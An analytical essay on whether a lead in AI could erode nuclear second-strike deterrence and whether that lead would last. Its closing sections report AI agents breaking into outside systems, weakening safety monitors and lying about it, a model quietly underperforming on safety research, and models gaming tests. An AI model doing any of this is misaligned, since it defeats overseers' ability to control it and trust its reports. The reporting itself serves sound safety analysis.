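The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia's armed forces had about 4,300 warheads and America's about 3,700. Each country kept roughly 1,700 on missiles or at bomber bases and the rest in storage. The Pentagon puts China's total at about 600, up from just over 200 in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

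Bombers carry some of these weapons, but they sit on known airfields in peacetime. Most of the others depend on three kinds of carrier.

| Carrier | Who has it | What protects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | US, Russia, China | Thick concrete, and a missile ready to launch within minutes | It never moves, and satellites can photograph it |
| Mobile launcher (a large truck) | Russia, China | It can drive away and hide | It normally stays in a known garrison in peacetime |
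| Submarine | US, Russia, China and others | It is very hard to find | It is easy to sink once found, and only some are at sea at any time |

In peacetime, most of an arsenal would therefore be at known locations when a surprise attack came. In a crisis, much more of it would be moving or underwater. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and American submarines usually carry about 90.

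Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, stopping the order to fire from reaching them, or shooting them down after launch. The blogger Govind Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make all three much easier. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), he argues that they have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth.

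### Finding and destroying everything at once

Silos are easy to find, but an attacker has to hit them before their missiles launch. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. All three countries have satellites and radars that would detect it, and all three allow themselves to fire back before it lands. But missiles launched on a low path from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a 2006 estimate that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. Such an attack wouldn't need AI, although AI could help plan it.

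The estimate comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who in 2017 examined how accuracy was changing nuclear war. According to Pimpale, if half of all warheads landed within 50 metres of their targets, a 5-kiloton warhead, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy a hardened silo. With an accuracy of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving the miss distance cuts the power needed to about an eighth.

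Smaller explosions would kill far fewer civilians. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people through fallout alone. Pimpale thinks very small, precise warheads could reduce the total to tens of thousands, and he points out that governments have been willing to start wars that deadly. If he is right, a leader might find a first strike easier to order. But accuracy doesn't help an attacker find targets, and the death toll would be that low only if the other side didn't retaliate.

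Mobile launchers are the easier kind of hidden weapon to find. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and commercial ones can already pick out moving trucks. The United States plans to launch the first of a new group of these satellites in 2028. With enough of them overhead, a launcher in the open would always be in view. Winter-Levy agrees that AI is well suited to searching the images and could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard.

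However, the defences are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, cloth over the mesh blocks cameras, and decoy launchers waste the attacker's warheads. Pimpale himself thinks a defender could set these up within months. The attacker might then use lasers in orbit to detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, and the defender would have to seal these mesh tunnels or run its trucks on electricity. Each step adds to the defender's costs, and eventually its cheap mobile force becomes expensive and confined to the tunnels. So a country with poor AI could protect its launchers for a while, but only if it knew they needed protection.

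### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

Submarines are much harder to find because seawater blocks nearly all radio and radar waves, so searchers mostly have to listen. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Pimpale proposes combining several methods to find and track submarines. A moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. In clear weather, laser pulses from orbit could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. AI would help pick out weak signals, combine data from different sensors and steer the drones.

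The US Navy was already good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed, then sent aircraft and submarines after them. An admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later recalled that his staff knew where every Soviet missile submarine was.

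Today's submarines are quieter, and the newer methods of detecting them all have limits. Lasers can't see through cloud or ice, and a captain can go deeper or slow down to leave less of a wake. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times farther away receives a thousandth of the signal. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetic detector from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometres. It would cover about 113 square kilometres, so covering the world's oceans (361 million square kilometres) at once would take about 3.2 million of them. An attacker wouldn't need to watch the whole ocean, especially if the enemy kept its submarines near home, as Russia and China do. But Winter-Levy points out that the attacker would then have to put sensors in waters that the enemy's navy patrols.

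Pimpale also has some hope for detecting neutrinos, particles that stream out of every nuclear reactor and pass through almost anything. Physicists recently used a detector of only 3 kilograms to catch roughly 400 neutrinos from a power station in four months, but it stood about 20 metres from the reactor. At 20 kilometres it would have caught a millionth as many, or about one every 800 years. A quantum effect might make detectors vastly more sensitive, but Pimpale acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

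The defender can also create false targets, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search, since underwater drones could learn to imitate a missile submarine. The analyst Tom Stefanick, whom both sides cite, concluded in 2025 that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

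Pimpale answers that the side with better AI could improve its sensors faster than the other side could redesign its submarines. He thinks a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, while a satellite might take one or two. This is a good argument about hulls but a weaker one about decoys, which the defender could build as quickly as the attacker builds drones.

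OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how serious the difference in speed could be. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now. By 2040 sensing would have made a century of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, meant to serve into the 2080s. Before the last submarine went on its first patrol, sensing would be some 50 years beyond what its designers could have expected at the end of its service life.

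The factor of ten is only an assumption, and much of the work would still require slow trials at sea. If progress instead ran at 2.2 or 6.25 times the normal speed, the two rates worked out earlier for a missile programme, the sensors of 2040 would match those otherwise expected in 2052 or 2092. The submarines might be safe for decades in the first case and at serious risk in the second. Even a century of ordinary progress might not make the oceans transparent.

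### How sure would an attacker have to be?

A first strike has to succeed against every target at almost the same moment. The table shows the chance of destroying all of them if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
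| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

In reality the results wouldn't be independent. A search method that worked on one submarine would probably work on others, which would help the attacker. But a decoy that fooled the system once might fool it everywhere, and because nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real submarines, the attacker would find out only after starting a nuclear war. Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. Most presidents would surely have some doubts, even if the AI was right.

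### Cutting the chain of command

Instead of attacking the weapons, an attacker might prevent anyone from ordering their use. This approach suits AI best because much of the work is finding flaws in software. According to Lalwani, the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio stations. Pimpale expects much of the software to be old and full of flaws.

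Communication with submarines is a weak point, because few kinds of radio signal reach them under water. The US Navy relies on very low frequencies, and its transmitters on land are easy targets. The aircraft that would replace them broadcast at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1,800 for a land station, so an enemy might be able to jam them. Killing a country's leaders would also delay its response. Pimpale guesses that the delay would be about ten minutes, which could give the attacker's missiles time to hit silos before the missiles inside are launched.

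Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons use simple mid-20th-century technology and aren't connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. Command systems also have backups that use different software and frequencies, and some bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, which Winter-Levy warns could start a war.

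Even complete success in cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response. The captain opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for use if an attack kills its leaders. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically. Pimpale, who cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, thinks it only passes the decision to officers in a bunker. In either case, an attacker who destroyed Moscow could still expect nuclear retaliation.

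Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to adopt such systems, or to let more people order a launch, if they come to fear AI. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. These precautions would make a first strike less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

AI has recently become better at hacking, which makes hacking the most likely source of a sudden advantage. But the advantage might last only minutes or hours, and the attacker would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons in that time.

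### Intercepting what survives

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). It built them with countries such as North Korea in mind. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at every warhead would raise the chance to 96 per cent (1 − 0.45⁴), but then there would be enough for only 11 warheads, and a single submarine can launch many more than that. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent, even if the enemy used no decoys.

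More interceptors would help, but so far they have cost too much. Pimpale's argument centers on the cost-exchange ratio, which also explained the trouble with using Patriots against cheap Iranian drones. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend $10 to cancel each dollar the attacker spends, and will lose the race. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only 10 cents for each of the attacker's dollars.

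This example treats each missile as one target, but many missiles carry several warheads. If a $1 million missile released eight warheads and the defender fired four interceptors at each, the defender would spend $3.2 million even at the lower price. Cheap decoys would raise the cost further, unless AI got much better at telling them from warheads.

It is also uncertain whether AI could make interceptors so much cheaper. Pimpale found that two rocket-launch companies spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches. If AI made research, development and administration free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For costs to fall to a tenth, production and launches would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale argues that production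 could become that much cheaper, since the price of many parts mostly reflects engineering and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to tell which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

### Interceptors in orbit

Defenders could avoid the problem of multiple warheads by hitting a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released anything. They would have only a few minutes, so the interceptors would have to be close, and for launches deep inside Russia or China that means in orbit. But satellites keep moving, and most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many an effective defence would need. A simplified version of their method is

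reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − time before the interceptor starts)

interceptors in orbit for each missile ≈ Earth's surface area ÷ (π × reach²)

North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds in a model by the American Physical Society (2025). If the defender takes 45 seconds to detect the launch and respond, an interceptor moving at 4 kilometres a second can reach a missile up to 500 kilometres away. The defender would then need about 650 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach. An older liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds would require only about 170 interceptors.

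The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a higher figure of more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18. It cites no source, but the number probably comes from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which examined defences against this missile. The simple formula gives a lower number partly because it assumes interceptors reach full speed instantly. If acceleration time cut their reach to about 320 kilometres, the formula would also give 1,600.

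These numbers are for one missile. If North Korea fired ten from the same area at once, the defender would need ten times as many interceptors. Pimpale uses a rougher figure of 10,000 interceptors per missile, so he estimates that defending against a submarine firing ten missiles would take 100,000. He thinks an AI leader could build and launch them for about $20 billion, a small share of what the United States spends on defence each year.

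However, that estimate is based on a launch price of $100 a kilogram, which nobody offers yet. Stein and colleagues calculate that customers of SpaceX's Falcon 9 now pay about $4,200 a kilogram. If each interceptor weighs a tonne, as Pimpale assumes, launching 100,000 at that price would cost $420 billion, not including the interceptors. About a fifth would also fall out of orbit or fail each year and need replacing. Pimpale's plan therefore requires much cheaper rockets as well as better AI.

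The enemy could respond by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin long ago proposed one that would burn for 100 seconds, and the simple formula gives about 3,400 interceptors for each such missile instead of 650. The enemy could also avoid missiles by smuggling bombs into a port or using long-range torpedoes such as Russia's Poseidon, though Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works. Goldstein and Salib mention that a desperate state could threaten to ruin the world's climate by exploding a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which interceptors couldn't stop. But an attacker might not believe this threat, because the state would be killing its own people first.

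According to the American Physical Society, a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city, so a defence is decisive only if it is nearly perfect. Rivals start building more weapons long before a defence reaches that point. The society expects America's ability to stop even North Korean missiles to remain low for the next 15 years. Very fast AI-driven research could prove that forecast wrong, but the current system would have to improve a great deal.

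### Could three partial successes add up?

Pimpale's best argument is that none of these methods has to be perfect if an attacker combines them. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's 600 warheads and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 30. Three would get through. If the strike destroyed 99 per cent and the defences stopped 95 per cent of the remaining six, the chance of at least one getting through would still be about one in four. At the first pair of rates, eight or nine of Russia's 1,700 or so deployed warheads would get through.

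Experts disagree about whether such numbers would deter an attack. As Winter-Levy explains, many academics think that a country can't meaningfully win a nuclear war if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. American governments have long held instead that losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20, and that a country able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. If the governments are right, AI could give a country more power over a nuclear rival even without making a perfect first strike possible.

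That power would still fall short of the strong version of the claim. If the leader risked losing three cities by carrying out a threat, it could perhaps still win a dispute over an island, but it is hard to see why a rival would surrender its independence to a country that also had so much to lose. Another reason for caution is that the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to obey between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But it had few bombs then and no quick way to deliver them, so a first strike using superintelligent AI might be more tempting.

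### Buying time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between that of Pimpale and that of Winter-Levy and Lalwani. It accepts that an attacker could rarely be certain enough to strike, and that a defensive system would take years to build. But it argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is useful only if the country can use it to improve its own AI and find new ways to protect its weapons. A country without advanced AI would slowly fall behind until its arsenal no longer protected it.

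The essay's answer depends on the country. The United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, even though China has far fewer warheads than Russia, because China has its own AI industry and could keep adapting. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and forces would eventually become obsolete unless another country, such as China, helped. The smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable, since they have fewer warheads and often depend on larger countries for food, fuel or trade.

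The side with the AI lead might never need to launch a first strike. It could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rival, but nobody knows how many it could make before provoking one. It could also damage the rival's industry in ways that were hard to trace. It might even use AI to persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was pointless, although they could ask their own AI systems to check the arguments.

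The conclusion about China seems sound as long as its AI stays close to America's. The conclusion about Russia is less convincing. The essay compares Russia's prospects with the collapse of the Soviet Union, but North Korea has stayed independent despite being far poorer than its enemies. Many of the best ways to hide weapons, such as nets, tunnels and decoys, are cheap and simple. Russia could probably maintain these for a long time, although they might not be enough against weapons nobody has yet imagined.

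Much depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. If it does, Winter-Levy argues, there would be a dangerous period before that country catches up. A rival would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond. But it might not notice if an AI suddenly became much better at finding launchers in satellite images that its enemy already had. Even then, Winter-Levy expects that governments would need time to test the new ability and agree to rely on it.

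Deterrence also assumes that the attacker cares about losing its cities. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI with copies of itself in many places might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the rest could rebuild. An obedient AI would presumably share its government's fear of losing millions of citizens, but one that had escaped control might not. Nuclear weapons could therefore deter other states much better than they would deter such an AI.

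### When belief is enough

Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if such a strike isn't possible. If a government thinks a rival's AI may soon be able to find its submarines, Pimpale expects it to build more warheads, give itself less time to decide and rely more on firing before the enemy's missiles land. It may also try to damage the rival's satellites or AI industry while it still can.

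Pruet and colleagues explain that a country's incentive to attack depends on how fast it expects AI to progress. If AI improves gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from waiting. If it expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough, attacking first may seem less bad than waiting. For example, a government might consider a war now 40 per cent as bad as being permanently at its rival's mercy. It would then prefer war if it thought the chance of such a breakthrough was above 40 per cent, whether or not the breakthrough was coming.

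Governments may find it very hard to estimate that chance. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and some officials in Washington refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that there will probably be no similar way to detect another country's first superintelligence. It also advises American officials not to talk about AI as a wonder weapon, because a frightened rival may believe them.

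A government that has cut its decision time to a few minutes for fear of its rival's AI might act on a false alarm before learning that it is false. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack and ordered their spies to look for signs of one, in a programme called Operation RYaN. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as a missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Three years earlier, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, had received a call in the middle of the night about hundreds of incoming missiles. He was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a second call that there was no attack.

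## Would the country that builds the AI keep the advantage?

A government that hopes to dominate others through AI is counting on its lead to last and its AI to obey. It may have no time to use its advantage if rivals catch up within months, and it loses that advantage if the AI stops obeying.

### How far behind are the followers?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of AI has come from the United States, according to an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests and estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

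A country with no AI industry can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In hacking, the lag was six to seven months by October 2026. The leading open model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could still turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

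The AI gap between the United States and China has shrunk and grown again. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and about 9 that November. In a later comparison in the report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 158.

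Other measures make the race look even closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in test scores at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. But such percentages can understate the gap when models score close to the maximum. If one model scores 95 out of 100 and another scores 92, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the second model makes 60 per cent more mistakes.

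In late November the gap seemed likely to grow again because the United States was restricting access to chips and American companies were trying to stop rivals from copying their models. Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as a result, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

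These comparisons all use released models. American companies have better unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer, although Chinese companies may be holding some back too. Even so, a lead of four to nine months is not AI dominance, because the follower can match the leader's current systems within a year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The lead could grow if the best AI helped its makers build the next one faster. The best outside evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

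However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. A user of the online forum LessWrong replotted the remaining data in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that the points also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger kind of model, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate.

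If progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. AI improves through greater computing power and through better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply between a third and a half of the progress, and its growth hasn't sped up. Methods would then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers, and it also takes computers to run their experiments. If the two matter equally, then

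pace of new methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, finding methods three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the guess to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many, so a rival may not be able to catch up by spending more.

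OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training, before they learn to reason or follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' prediction error on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

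The jump may have a more ordinary cause than AI improving itself. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the jump was partly catch-up and may not continue. The measure also misses much of the progress made in later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from those stages. gw's explanation is plausible for OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

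In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson finds strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research itself, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't prevent any speed-up from the start, though it could still slow progress later.

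Faster research lengthens a country's lead only if its rival doesn't speed up as well. Epoch AI finds that open models trail the frontier by about four months, or eight points, which implies that the frontier moves about two points a month. The table starts from that gap and shows the position a year later.

| What happens during the year | Gap in points | Months since the leader was at the rival's level | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
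|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both double their pace at once | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival doubles its pace four months after the leader | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 32 | 8 | 16 |

Most published estimates are backward-looking, like those in the third column. If only the leader sped up, they would show a lag of eight months when the rival needed 16 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. But companies sell their AI around the world, so researchers in a rival country may get some of the same help at about the same time.

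### Copying, theft and chips

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that some people expect rivals to imitate any breakthrough quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. Which view is right depends largely on how the followers have kept up so far.

One cheap method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it without permission on a large scale. SCSP reports that, according to Anthropic, four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Operators linked to Alibaba allegedly made more than 28 million of these exchanges in about six weeks. Another company, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version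 of Claude within a day of that version's release.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. But AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models to train Chinese ones. SCSP warns that this doesn't show how much of China's progress came from copying, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances of their own.

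Distillation works only on models that a follower can use. If a government kept its best AI for its own armed forces, rivals would have no answers to copy. They could still try to steal the model, because a trained model is a set of computer files. Theft has closed a military lead before. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested four years after the American one, was largely a copy of an American design that spies had obtained.

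Published research and open models also help followers, who can study and build on them. Engineers who change jobs or return home take what they know with them.

A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With a tenth of the computing power, a rival could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same AI, so it would have far fewer artificial engineers and hackers. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that the G7 countries and their partners are level with China in AI models but dominant in chips and cloud computing. America's lead in computing power may therefore last longer than its lead in models, unless Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei catch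 up.

### A lead of months and weapons that take years

Even the longest current estimate of the lead is short compared with the time it takes to build weapons. In the earlier example of a missile programme, AI that did the thinking ten times faster cut development from 15 years to about seven. A rival eight months behind would have equally good AI more than six years before the first missile was ready.

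The leader would keep some of its gains, though. If the rival's factories and test ranges were equally good, an eight-month lead in AI could become an eight-month lead in missiles, because the rival would start and finish its own missile eight months later. That lead would help a country that chose when to start a war far more than one that wanted to deter attacks for decades.

Faster progress would make the same eight months matter more. If the leader's weapons improved at ten times the normal pace while other countries' improved at the normal pace, the leader would be six years ahead after eight months, which is still far short of the gap in the Gulf War.

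A short lead is most useful for hacking, because a government can use a new method of attack almost as soon as its AI finds one. A short lead could also help the leader win allies. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. Such an alliance could outlast the technical lead, particularly if its members had come to rely on the leader's AI. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing on behalf of the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that most advocates of racing don't explain what a country should do with its lead.

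### Does it matter who invents the technology?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the race to be first gets too much attention. In the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries become powerful by spreading important technologies through their whole economies. This takes decades and depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant ones.

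Ding's first case is Britain in the decades around 1800. France was at least as strong in science, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery, and it industrialised first.

The second case is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German chemists were the best in the world. But American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economic power.

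In the third case, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States in the 1980s, when its companies led in consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because Americans trained more people in computing and spread computers more widely through their economy.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States had more people and natural resources than Germany, and Japan's economy suffered badly when its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Still, the cases show that a country can lead in the most admired technology of its time and gain less from it than a rival does.

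Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied a similar argument to war. They studied electricity, which changed armed forces slowly and in many small ways, from radio to shell factories. They expect AI to help armies more through many ordinary improvements than through any single machine, and to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

China's government seems to agree with Ding about priorities. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that it aims to use AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services, rather than to reach AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay on the rivalry, likewise argues that the two countries are following different paths to AI leadership, so there is no single point at which one of them wins. But Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at inventing technologies than at getting its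 businesses to use them. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in internet-connected devices, such as cars and machines, but behind in software and services.

A country could also lead in AI and still lose influence. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the global spread of Chinese models threatens American security whatever advantage the United States has in AI. For example, if dozens of governments ran their hospitals and ports on cheap Chinese models, China might gain more influence over them than the maker of a better but more expensive model.

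The main reply to Ding is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Ding's theory depends on people learning new skills, which is slow. Binder argues that AI that could do any job would already have those skills. It could also teach the people who still had jobs to do. One small sign of this is that the best AI score on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, according to Epoch AI. A model that can spot an upside-down panel could guide an untrained worker through a repair that used to need a technician.

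If this reply is right, Ding's historical cases are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread within a country. But that would give little advantage to the country that invents the AI, because AI that can teach people to use it would be just as easy for a rival's workers to learn. Open-weight models were also only about seven months behind on the furniture test.

### The builders are gorillas too

A long lead would still be no use to a country that couldn't control its AI. In the original analogy, the apes that build the cleverer species lose control of their future along with all the other apes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks people who want America to win the race why the United States should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant. The question is hardest to answer for supporters of the strong version of the claim,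 because they expect the most powerful AI.

In 2026, companies repeatedly struggled to control AI systems well short of superintelligence. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June, one agent broke into an Australian government health portal. A month later, OpenAI's own research systems were breached during a set of tests called ExploitGym. OpenAI then described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so.

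Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

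Defence ministries may be more worried by OpenAI's report in November that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers described a coding task as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described a matching task as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and its monitors mostly missed it. An AI might have similar doubts about designing weapons. If it hid them, its owner could go to war wrongly believing that a torpedo was as good as the AI could make it.

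Tests may not reveal such problems, because a model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave well only until the test is over. METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in a public lecture in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores whether or not they have helped anyone, and that the models are learning to game the grading. A model trained this way might obey its owner only until it became too capable for anyone to check its work.

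### Are these faults that engineers can fix?

Other people see the incidents of 2026 as the ordinary troubles of a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for treating AI as normal technology, think people can keep control of it with familiar methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. The break-ins at Anthropic fit this view well, because somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake, and companies can prevent that kind of mistake.

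Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. METR found in August 2025 that leading models struggled to get past a monitor that read their reasoning, and in September 2026 its researchers described a monitor that can block an agent's individual actions. Not every model has the fault found in GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two kinds of task. Armed forces also have centuries of experience in using people who might disobey, and they rarely let anyone launch a nuclear weapon alone.

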